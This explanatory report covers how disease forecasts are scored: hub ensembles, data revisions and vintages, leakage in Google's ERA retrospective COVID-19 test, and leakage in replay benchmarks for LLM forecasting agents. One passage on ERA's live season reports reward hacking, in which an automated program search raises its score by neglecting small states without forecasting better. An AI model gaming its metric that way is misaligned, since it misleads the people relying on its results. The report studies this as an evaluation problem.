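The evaluators also ranked the models separately for every combination of week, place and horizon. The rankings varied greatly, and every model came first for some forecasts. The ensemble was in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, which no other model managed, but it came first less often than any other model. This is expected of a median, which sits in the middle of the submitted forecasts. Some other model is nearly always closer to the outcome, but which one changes each time and can't be known beforehand. Some models usually ranked near either the top or the bottom, because they made narrow forecasts that scored very well when right and very badly when wrong.

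Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those for one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had roughly three to four times as much error at 20 weeks as at one. But the baseline got worse faster than many of the models did. Only 11 models had a better average score than the baseline one week ahead, while 19 did four weeks ahead. Over a single week, the last reported number is already a good forecast, so models have little room to improve on it.

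### Turning points

The average scores obscure errors in the weeks that mattered most to hospitals. The models, including the ensemble, generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. The ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts were worst in January 2021, near the winter peak, when 9 of the 26 other models beat it. Its four-week-ahead forecasts were worst in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 beat it.

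Cramer, Ray and colleagues looked more closely at four waves. In North Dakota's autumn wave of 2020 and Florida's Delta wave of 2021, some of the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In the Louisiana and Michigan waves, the intervals contained the outcome often enough, but only because they were very wide.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues warn against relying on scores from turning points alone, even though forecasts are most useful in those weeks, because evaluators can identify turning points only afterwards. A model that predicted a dramatic change every week would score very well on such a test, since its false alarms in other weeks would not count. The researchers know of no easy way to adapt a proper score so that it rewards good forecasts both at turning points and in other weeks.

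Forecasts of cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories. According to the abstract, most case forecasts beat it, which doesn't fit the paper's results. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at any geographic scale. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew.

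Cramer and colleagues record that in September 2021, before the study was finished, the hub shortened the horizon of its main case ensemble from four weeks to one because the longer forecasts were unreliable. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that December. The last set it posted had the highest WIS of the whole period, and in most places the reported number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

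Deaths are easier to predict than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so a model can use current case reports to forecast them. Cases have no early signal as dependable. When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most teams' case forecasts, although it always predicts no change. According to Lopez and colleagues, it did so only because its intervals were wider. On their account, the teams scored worse for the same reason the narrow forecast did in the worked example when 160 patients turned up.

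Forecasts of deaths can also go wrong when they rely on total case counts. In Germany in November 2020, total cases levelled off and several models predicted that deaths would too. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the models missed the continued rise in cases among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die. Most models did not take age into account, and in the study's last week most of them predicted far too few deaths.

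The German-Polish ensemble performed well but did not clearly outperform every individual model. For German cases one week ahead, its mean WIS was 8,094, against 12,998 for the baseline, but one team's model scored 5,709. A single model also scored slightly better than the ensemble on Polish deaths. The organisers tried giving more weight to models with good recent scores and found no systematic benefit. The test lasted only ten weeks, so each one-week-ahead target had only ten outcomes per country. Germany's cases were also roughly flat for about half of that time, which improved the score of the baseline, since it always predicts a plateau. The result is weak evidence against ensembles, but it shows that an ensemble's advantage may not be visible in a single season.

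### Influenza and the newer evidence

The FluSight results for hospital admissions are similar. According to Mathis and colleagues, 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. Both totals include the baseline. The ensemble came second in the first season and fifth in the second. Only one model, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the ensemble in both seasons.

In the second season, influenza arrived early and rose steeply. Averaged over the season, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 86% of outcomes one week ahead, but in the worst week, in November 2022, they contained only 29%. Four weeks ahead, the lowest weekly figure was 15%. Only one model, which relied on human judgement, kept its coverage above 80% from October to January. It was excluded from the main comparison because it had not submitted the minimum number of forecasts required to keep the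 ranking fair.

A longer record suggests that the ensemble's good results were not luck. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25 and found the CDC's ensemble among the top forecasts every year. No type of model was consistently the best. Statistical models generally did better than other types at forecasting doctor visits for influenza-like illness, but not consistently after the CDC switched the target to hospital admissions.

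Teams that had taken part for more years also tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice and feedback may explain this, and Hines and colleagues read it as a benefit of staying involved. But weaker teams may be quicker to drop out, in which case the teams that stayed would be more accurate on average even if none of them had improved.

The ECDC has run a European hub called RespiCast since 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers two winters of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and most rounds. Its prediction intervals were generally reliable but somewhat too narrow, especially in certain countries. The ensemble did relatively worse in some weeks,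 probably in part because fewer teams had submitted forecasts.

### How many models, and which ones?

The number of teams matters because most hubs depend on volunteers. Becker and colleagues tested its effect using a year of the European hub's forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in five countries. They built every possible ensemble of two or more models from the models with enough submitted forecasts, and compared each with the ensemble of all available models.

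Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble from two models to four, and further gains were small. Nearly all ensembles of four or more beat the baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so the choice of models mattered less. Combining different types of model gave no clear advantage over combining models of the same type. This is surprising because, in theory, accurate models that disagree should correct each other's errors. The finding is tentative, since there were few single-type ensembles to compare.

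Some small ensembles beat the full one, but they could be identified only in hindsight. When the researchers chose the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, as an organiser could have done at the time, they found no consistent improvement. They advise hubs to collect about four to six models and take the plain median. The available models included no near-copies and no clearly poor ones, so this advice may not hold for a hub that attracts either. For instance, several entries built on the same commercial language model might be much more alike than any of the models studied.

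Other hubs have had more success with weighting. In 2017–18, a group of influenza forecasters ran an ensemble weighted by past performance alongside the CDC's simple average, and its accuracy persuaded the CDC to adopt the method for the following season, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (2019). The difference in results may depend on how stable the models' performance is. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) reports that in the US COVID-19 hub, weighting worked well for deaths, where the models' performance was good and stable, and less well for cases, where it varied from week to week. Influenza forecasting before the pandemic was probably more like forecasting COVID-19 deaths. Lutz and colleagues report that the same team had the highest overall skill in four successive FluSight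 seasons, from 2014–15 to 2017–18.

### Why is one model better than another?

Hubs are much better at showing which models did well than at showing why. In the US study of deaths, four of the seven best individual models used data beyond reported cases, hospitalisations and deaths, such as figures on people's movements, and three did not. This doesn't show whether the extra data helped, because the models differed in many other ways. To find out, someone would have to run the same model with and without those data. The hub collected forecasts for immediate use, not results from such experiments, which Cramer, Ray and colleagues describe as a limitation of their study.

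A model's good score can be hard to explain. LNQ-ens1, the best US model of COVID-19 cases, combined three machine-learning models using weights that its team chose by hand each week. It beat the hub's ensemble on most measures, and its coverage was close to the right level even when cases were rising or falling fast. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether it did well because of one of the three models, a particular dataset, the hand weighting or something else. Its team also stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how well it would have predicted the two surges that the other models forecast poorly.

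The scores are hard to explain, partly because hubs require so little information about the models. Teams gave the US hub short descriptions that varied in detail, and some teams changed their models along the way, so evaluators had a long record of scores for models they understood only roughly. Mathis and colleagues also found influenza scores hard to explain. The best models in both seasons were of several different kinds, and the researchers could not identify any characteristic associated with success.

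To answer questions about causes, Lopez and colleagues recommend removing one feature of a model at a time and rerunning the model on past data that no longer change. Such a study would be retrospective, so it would lack the protection against hindsight that a hub provides.

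## What happens when the data used for scoring are later revised?

Lopez and colleagues recommended running experiments on past data that no longer change. Recent data rarely qualify, because health agencies keep correcting their counts for weeks or months after publishing them. A live hub cannot wait for these corrections, so its teams forecast from partly wrong counts, and its organisers must later decide which version of the outcome to score against. Anyone who tests a model on a past season must also give it the uncorrected numbers that forecasters had at the time. Google did not do this when it tested an AI system called ERA, which probably made the system look better than it was.

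### Why the counts change

Many corrections come from late reports. If a hospital misses a weekly deadline, the agency adds its patients to the right week once the report arrives. The newest week is therefore usually the least complete, although forecasts tend to depend on it more than on any other. Reporting often slows over holidays, when the people who fill in the forms are away.

Agencies also reclassify cases. A laboratory may find that a patient with suspected influenza had a different virus, or an agency may start counting probable deaths along with confirmed ones, so a corrected count can be lower or higher than the original. Sometimes an agency discovers a backlog of cases and adds them all at once. If it doesn't know the date of each case, it may assign them all to the day of the discovery, which creates a false jump in the data.

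A person will spot some errors that a program will miss. The German data for 12 October 2020 first showed zero new COVID-19 cases and later showed 2,467. Nobody following the epidemic would have believed the zero, because the second wave was beginning. But a program that read the file automatically could have accepted it, and any weekly total that included that day would have been 2,467 cases too low.

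Large corrections are common even where nothing looks wrong with the data. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) examined weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each place and forecasting date, they compared the latest count that forecasters had with the corrected count for the same week. The two counts differed by 1% or less in a fifth of cases and by more than 25% in 18% of cases. The largest relative correction was 380%, and the largest absolute correction was 603 admissions.

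### Data vintages

A data vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later corrections. Each column in the invented example below is one vintage of the same hospital admissions data.

| Admissions in | Published after week 1 | Published after week 2 | Published after week 3 | Published at season's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 300 | 380 | 400 | 400 |
| Week 2 | | 330 | 410 | 420 |
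| Week 3 | | | 310 | 390 |

After week 3, a forecaster would see 400, 410 and 310, and might conclude that the epidemic was falling fast. The corrected numbers are 400, 420 and 390, which is close to flat. The apparent fall comes mostly from missing reports, and a similar fall would appear at the end of every vintage in which the newest week is incomplete.

### Which version of the outcome should count?

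If the organisers scored forecasts for week 2 against the first figure, 330, they could publish the scores at once, and later corrections wouldn't change the ranking. But a team that forecast 420, the number of people the hospitals actually admitted, would score worse than a team that forecast 330. Scoring against first figures rewards teams for predicting what the agency will publish, including its mistakes. A team might gain more from studying which hospitals report late at Christmas than from studying the virus. Under this rule, the best possible forecast for Germany on 12 October 2020 would have been zero. First figures are useful mainly to people who will react to the published number itself, such as a press officer preparing for next week's headline.

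Organisers could instead score forecasts against the figure published after a fixed delay, such as four weeks. By then most late reports should be in, and every week's count has had the same time to be updated. This rewards teams for forecasting a nearly complete count, including the patients that the first reports miss. If the organisers announce the delay beforehand, they can't pick a more convenient version afterwards. But the scores arrive later, and they don't reflect a backlog that the agency finds in the third month.

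Scoring against the final figure rewards teams for forecasting the epidemic itself, because that figure is usually the closest to what happened. In practice, "final" means the latest figure on the day the organisers download the data. If they do this at the end of May, the count for late October has had seven months of corrections and the count for mid-May has had about two weeks. Later corrections may change scores that are already public. A change of definition can also lower the score of a team that correctly forecast the count under the old definition. If the organisers choose the download date after seeing the forecasts, they could use that choice to decide who wins a close contest.

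For public health, a later figure is probably better than the first one, because patients need beds even if the hospital hasn't reported them yet. The comparison between teams in a live hub stays fair because they all forecast from the same flawed data, though they may feel cheated when the organisers score them against corrected data.

### Forecasting the corrections

When late figures decide the score, a team can do better by predicting the corrections as well as the epidemic. Estimating the true current count from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. A simple method uses old vintages to work out what share of the final count has usually arrived after a given delay. If $n_d$ is the count after a delay of $d$ weeks and $p_d$ is the usual share, the estimate of the final count is

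$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_d}{p_d}$$

If first counts usually contain about 77% of the final number, dividing the 310 admissions first reported for week 3 by 0.77 gives an estimated final count of about 403. The true figure in the example is 390, so the estimate is much closer than the raw count. The share varies from week to week, so a good nowcast gives a range. A forecasting model that starts from that range will produce wider intervals when the latest data are unreliable.

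A German hub combined its forecasting models with a nowcasting step throughout the 2024–25 winter because health authorities later revised every indicator it forecast. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes eight models of visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and of hospital admissions for severe ones. The nowcasts performed well overall, but some models' estimates were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. This could happen if a model estimated reporting delays from the holiday weeks and kept adding many cases to account for late reports after reporting had returned to normal.

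The turning point was still hard to predict after correcting the latest counts. Many of the German models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, some predicted the downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February.

Researchers need old vintages both to build nowcasting models and to test any model fairly on a past season. An agency that overwrites its file destroys them. An archive preserves them by storing each number with both the week it describes and the day the agency published it. A researcher can then request the data as they stood on 18 December, for example, and get the same incomplete counts that forecasters saw that day.

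Bracher and Funk point to an open repository of COVID-19 indicators, described in 2021, as one such system. They also mention EpiBenchmark, a new tool, only at version 0.0.1 in 2026, that retrieves data as they stood on past dates and freezes the outcome data so that others can reproduce the scores. Economists have the same difficulty with revised government statistics, and Dean Croushore wrote a handbook chapter on forecasting with such data in 2006. According to Bracher and Funk, researchers who test new models against hub archives still regularly fail to reconstruct the data available at the time. Many use the revised data and merely list this as a limitation.

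### How Google's ERA appeared to beat the CDC ensemble

The most prominent example is a test of Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), Google's system for writing scientific software. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) gave ERA tasks in six fields, from genetics to numerical integration, in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in 2026. Users supply a problem description, some data and a score to improve. A language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to try to improve the score. ERA repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

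A method called tree search decides which program ERA should rewrite next. Always rewriting the best program so far could leave the search stuck on an idea that has stopped improving. ERA therefore picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

$$\text{RankScore}(u) + c\,\frac{1}{|T|}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

The first term is higher for programs that rank well among the $|T|$ programs written so far. In the second term, $V(u)$ is the number of times the search has visited the program or its descendants, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all programs. This term is larger for programs that ERA has rarely tried to improve. The constant $c$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much ERA explores such programs. This lets the search return to a much older program when a promising line of changes stops producing improvements.

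Tree search works better than asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best one. On an influenza forecasting task, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a validation score of 93.07 with tree search and 106.55 with independent attempts (lower is better).

For COVID-19, ERA had to forecast hospital admissions in the same format as the teams in the CDC's hub, with 23 quantiles for each of 52 states and territories, for the current week and each of the next three. For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA searched through 2,000 programs for the one that did best on the preceding six weeks, and the researchers then used it to forecast. The only other data ERA received were population figures.

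Aygün and colleagues called the resulting set of forecasts Google Retrospective. Its mean WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the CDC ensemble's 29.1. The ensemble had historically been very hard to beat, so this was an impressive result for a system that wrote its own programs.

The researchers also had ERA reproduce eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions and combine them in pairs. In one successful combination, a model built on long-term seasonal averages gave a machine-learning model a stable starting point. These experiments, along with ideas from two other Google research tools, produced 14 strategies that scored better than the ensemble. But they had tried more than 30 strategies and compared them over only three weekly rounds in April 2025, so some of the 14 may have beaten it by chance.

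ERA selected each program using data from earlier weeks and then forecast later ones, so no program could copy the outcomes. But Aygün and colleagues took all the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, near the end of the season, and they acknowledge in their methods section "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". ERA therefore received corrected numbers, while the teams behind the CDC ensemble had forecast from whatever numbers were available each week.

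Soon after the first version of the paper appeared, a University of Virginia researcher who had submitted forecasts to the COVID-19 hub discussed it in a September 2025 blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*. The researcher called the result intriguing but wanted to see it repeated live. The researcher had seen models that looked strong on historical data fail in real time, and gave late and corrected reports as one reason.

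### How corrected data improve a forecast

The invented table shows how large the advantage can be for a simple rule which predicts that next week's count will equal this week's. A live forecaster using the rule after week 1 sees 300 admissions and predicts 300 for week 2. The final count for week 2 is 420, so the error is 120. A researcher who tests the same rule a year later starts from the corrected week 1 count of 400, so the error is only 20. For a forecast with no stated uncertainty, the WIS equals this error, so the score improves from 120 to 20 even though the rule is the same.

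This is leakage, because the program has received information from after the forecast date. The corrected count for week 1 includes reports that arrived only in weeks 2 and 3. The program's input never includes the outcome it has to predict, which may be why the problem is easy to miss.

Revised data could affect a system like ERA in two ways, because its programs forecast from corrected numbers and it also chooses among programs by how well they did on corrected numbers. The latest count in such data is always reliable, so the search will tend to select programs that rely on it. Those programs could do badly in a live hub, where the latest count may be missing a quarter of the patients.

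### The re-analysis

Aygün and colleagues attributed the improvement to "superior predictive accuracy across diverse temporal regimes, rather than statistical artifacts". Bracher and Funk disagreed, and their first evidence came from the published results. In the round dated 28 December 2024, the mean WIS was 49 for Google's forecasts and 73 for the ensemble. That round accounted for 28% of the season's total difference, and it fell in the holidays, when corrections are especially large. In plots for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly did not line up with the corrected counts just before them, which suggested that the teams had been looking at different numbers.

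These were only hints, so Bracher and Funk asked Google's researchers for the forecasts themselves and received them. They then picked out the nine cases, each covering one place in one week, in which the last available count was later revised most in absolute terms. The mean WIS in these cases was 88 for Google and 189 for the ensemble. The nine cases were 0.6% of the 1,430 in the test but accounted for 20% of the reported gain.

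They then sorted all 1,430 cases by how much the last available count later changed. The right-hand column below shows Google's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means Google did better.

| Later change in the last available count | Share of cases | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| More than 1%, up to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| More than 5%, up to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
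| More than 10%, up to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.89 |

Google and the ensemble had about the same error where revisions barely changed the count, but Google's error was 31% smaller where the count changed by more than a quarter. Sorting by the number of admissions added or removed gave a similar result. The ratio of Google's error to the ensemble's was 1.01 where the count changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25.

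Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain. Their evidence that it explains much of the gain is very strong, but the table leaves some doubt about the rest. Google did slightly better in cases with corrections of 1% to 5% than in those with corrections of 5% to 10%, but it should have done worse if only the size of the correction mattered. Even without the cases with corrections above 25%, Google's error is 7% smaller than the ensemble's. Leakage can explain that remaining gain only if modest corrections helped as well.

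The corrections may well have helped ERA. The table sorts cases only by the change in the last count, but the counts for earlier weeks could have changed too, and ERA had selected its programs on corrected data throughout. However, cases without corrections may be unusual in ways unrelated to leakage. For example, places with few admissions will often have corrections of no more than one patient, and a better model may have little room to show its advantage in those places.

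Running ERA again on archived vintages of the data would test more directly how much of the 11% gain would remain without the leakage. Bracher and Funk instead analysed the forecasts ERA had already produced, which can show where the gain was concentrated but not exactly what ERA would have scored without the leakage. ERA seems to have been about level with the ensemble that season, and perhaps a little better.

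That would still be a good result, because in most seasons few individual models match a hub's ensemble, and ERA did so without the outside data that some teams use. Bracher and Funk call such performance impressive, though less spectacular than the published figure. Bracher helped run the German-Polish hub and may therefore favour live testing, but he and Funk have published their analysis code and Google's data are public, so others can check their analysis.

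The re-analysis covers only the season-long forecasts, so it doesn't show how the 14 other strategies would have performed with the data available at the time. Bracher and Funk promised to link any reply from ERA's developers. As of 6 August 2026, their manuscript contained no such link.

### The live season

By then Google had entered the hubs itself. In *Four ways Google Research scientists have been using Empirical Research Assistance*, Google Research (2026) reports that the company began sending weekly influenza forecasts to the CDC when the season's challenge opened in November 2025. Late that year it also joined the CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common infection that can be serious in babies and older people. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) confirms the influenza entry, listing a model from "Google Science AI" among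 its contributors.

Google had changed ERA considerably since the retrospective test, in which it picked one program for each forecasting period. In the live season, it combined the forecasts of several machine-written models into an ensemble. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that this ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles for all three diseases, even RSV, which had little past data to learn from.

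Martinson and colleagues also tested parts of the design on past data. They found that scoring the programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended job any better. On the ordinary scale, a few large states can dominate the average, so a search might improve its score while neglecting the small ones. They added an automated judge that checks whether a program follows the scientific theory the researchers told ERA to use.

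The live result is much stronger evidence than the retrospective one. Google submitted its forecasts before the outcomes existed, and its programs had to work from the same provisional counts as everyone else's. Working from provisional counts was a difficult test that season because influenza admissions peaked nationally in the week ending 27 December, in the middle of the holidays.

CDC, which runs the influenza hub, has also published its own evaluation. *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compares 39 models that submitted at least 75% of the required forecasts. CDC's own ensemble came seventh. It was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, but its intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. On the day the evaluation appeared, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model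 had come first. Shamsi works on the project and co-authored both ERA papers.

Six models finished ahead of the ensemble, so beating it was less of a distinction than in some earlier seasons. Finishing first among 39 models is more impressive, especially for a newcomer, but this was only one season, and models' ranks often change from one winter to the next.

The evidence for the other two diseases depends more on the people involved in the project. In April, Google Research described its forecasts as "at or near the top" of public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, the University of Massachusetts Amherst biostatistician who runs both leaderboards, is a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. Google discloses the consultancy, and the hubs' public files make it hard to bias a ranking unnoticed, but the leaderboards are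 not fully independent of the project.

Google's rankings chart uses the WIS on a logarithmic scale, which Martinson and colleagues recommend for choosing programs. The order might differ on the ordinary scale, as it did in Bosse and colleagues' UK contest. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, and Google Research relied on internal analyses that showed "similarly strong performance".

### Why both findings can be true

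Bracher and Funk find the live results convincing and see no conflict with their own findings. Google had switched from selecting single programs to using an ensemble, and ensembles had often outperformed individual models in the hubs long before ERA. Relative performance also varies a lot between seasons, even for the CDC's influenza ensemble.

The re-analysis found that ERA performed about as well as the ensemble in the cases where corrected data gave ERA no obvious advantage, so it did not show that ERA was a poor forecaster either. A system that matched the ensemble one winter could easily beat it the next after a substantial redesign. To measure what the redesign contributed, someone would have to run the old version of ERA on archived vintages of the 2025–26 data, one week at a time, and compare its forecasts with those that Google submitted live.

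## Can a replay of past dates replace waiting for the outcome?

Google had to wait a whole winter to learn how ERA performed live. Its retrospective test gave a score immediately but included corrected data. Many developers of AI forecasters try to get a quick score without hindsight by using a replay, a retrospective test in which a model sees only material dated before a chosen past day and then predicts what happened next.

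### How a replay works, and why developers want one

In a replay, testers pick a date after the model's training cutoff but long enough ago that the outcomes are now known. They gather documents that were public by that date and block anything later. The model does its research and states a probability, which the testers can score immediately. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses 1 July 2026 as its date. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for April to June will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Testers have been able to score that question since 13 August, when the statistics office released the figure.

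A developer who changes a forecasting bot's instructions must wait a few months for a live tournament to show whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the rival bots will have changed too, and nobody can rerun those months with the old instructions for comparison. With replay, FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecaster, could grade a new version on 1,907 past questions within hours, at a cost of about $2,000 per pass, according to its paper *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026).

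Because the questions and documents stay the same, FutureSearch can compare two versions question by question. In one such comparison, over 1,810 shared questions, its own system beat the best single model by 0.010 ± 0.003 on the Brier scale. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions, and a live season supplies only a few hundred. When FutureSearch ran the same models through different agent software, GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in its vendor's version, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at a comparable setting. This difference would almost certainly not have shown up on a live leaderboard.

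Replay works only for fairly short forecasts. FutureSearch uses questions that resolve within weeks or months, so that the outcomes are already known but came after the models' training data. A ten-year question with a known answer would have to date from 2016 or earlier, and current language models are trained on data from long after that.

### How later information gets in

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the material a model receives during the test from leakage through its training data. A replay has to prevent both. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways a replay can fail.

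Many replays have relied on a search engine's date filter, but pages change after publication and their listed dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

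El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and collected about 100 pages for each with Google's date filter. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One leak came from a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Another came from the sidebar of an otherwise harmless 2016 article.

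El Lahib and colleagues then gave an OpenAI model pages for 93 of the questions. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. With only the pages that leaked badly, it scored 0.108. The difference probably overstates how much leaks would distort an ordinary replay, because the researchers chose questions for which a page revealed the answer and removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside it.

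**Search engines trained on later data.** Even if every page is old, a modern search engine has learned from later events which old pages matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected the date with that subject before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Paleka and colleagues don't measure how much this helps a forecaster. The effect is also hard to filter out, since each page may be legitimate on its own.

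In a replay of past dates, the fact that a question was included can hint at its answer. For example, in 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the testers already have an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for similar reasons.

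Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, which is that the question can give away its answer. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. Nobody would ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions like this without giving it any news, and it chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

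A model's training data may extend past its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting.

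They did not measure how often models know things past their cutoffs, but others have measured how much it helps when questions fall before the cutoff. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, asked GPT-5.4 120 questions without letting it search, and it got 69.2% right. When they removed every question that had opened before its cutoff, its accuracy fell to 52.7%. The percentages imply that 55 questions remained and that GPT-5.4 had answered about 83% of the other 65 correctly. On stock-market trends, Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, found that models did 147% better on data from before their cutoffs than on later data. (The paper calls this figure an average in one place and a maximum in another.)

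### How newer replays try to close the leaks

The most direct fix for wrong dates is to save the pages while the question is still open. FutureSearch does this for its benchmark series, Bench to the Future. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,000 saved pages for each. Of the four single agents, the best, built on Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131, and the worst, built on Grok 4.20, had 0.165.

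The saved pages don't solve the ranking problem. When an agent searches, FutureSearch's software sends the query to today's Google and then drops any page that isn't in the collection, so later events can still affect which pages come first. Each edition also stops being a fair test once models have trained on data from after its questions were set. Claude Opus 4.7, with a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to know things about the second edition's questions that nobody could have known in October 2025.

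FutureSearch checked more carefully for memorised outcomes in the third edition, which now has 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5 came second, but its May 2026 training cutoff was worryingly close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch asked it about five events from that month, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. Its lead over other models was no larger on the questions closest to its training period, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of them. This is fairly good evidence that it had not memorised the outcomes, though FutureSearch acknowledges that knowing more about the spring's news may still have helped it search.

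Wang and colleagues avoid today's rankings by building their own search over about 20 million news pages captured before the chosen day. They add pages from the live web only after another model, which is given neither the question nor the answer, has checked them for information from after that day. That model withheld 16% of the pages. Agents given only the archive improved about four-fifths as much as agents given both the archive and the web. Since the archive can't contain later pages, most of the improvement from using both can't have come from leaked documents.

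Their reviewer is deliberately not given the answer. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) is given it, and Wang and colleagues point out that the filter once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination that happened to be right. Removing such forecasts could make a replay harder than the original task. *FutureSim* (2026) is stricter and disables web search, so agents can read only stored articles dated up to the simulated day.

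WorldReasoner, which has 345 questions, also hides every stored record dated after the simulated day. Across six models, accuracy averaged 58.7% without search and 68.8% with it. When Chi and colleagues let the agents search the current web instead, accuracy rose to 88.8%, which suggests roughly how much a replay could inflate a score if it didn't hide later records.

LEAF, from researchers at Google and the University of Virginia, continually renews its test set so that the questions fall after the models' training cutoffs. It still has to reconstruct what people knew on each date. Two models independently check every event its search agent finds and keep it only if they agree on when it became public and whether it is true. Tan and colleagues had 47 specialists audit 500 cases and found that the checks had cut leaks from 8.6% to 1.6%, with most of the remaining leaks off by one day. However,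 the dates were right in only 81% of cases even after the checks.

### Claims of superhuman forecasting

*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 report by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system was ahead only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to correct for systematic over- or underconfidence, which they did not do for the crowd. Before the adjustment, the system scored 0.0999.

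The system relied on date-filtered search results, which El Lahib and colleagues have since shown to be unreliable, and Liptay and colleagues note that others have documented leakage in the system's approach. The reported lead was also less than a fifth of the estimated margin of error. FutureSearch had a margin of 0.003 with about ten times as many questions, so a similar comparison on 177 questions would have a margin of roughly 0.01.

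In a 2025 report, another system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. This test was also retrospective. The system's developers used a language model to look for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. That rate is low, but the difference between the scores was only 0.003, so even a few leaks could matter.

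Metaculus staff distrust such claims because of the leaks and statistical noise, and because human experts have done better in their own comparisons on live questions. FutureSearch, which enters bots in the Metaculus tournaments, agrees that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat every bot in earlier seasons.
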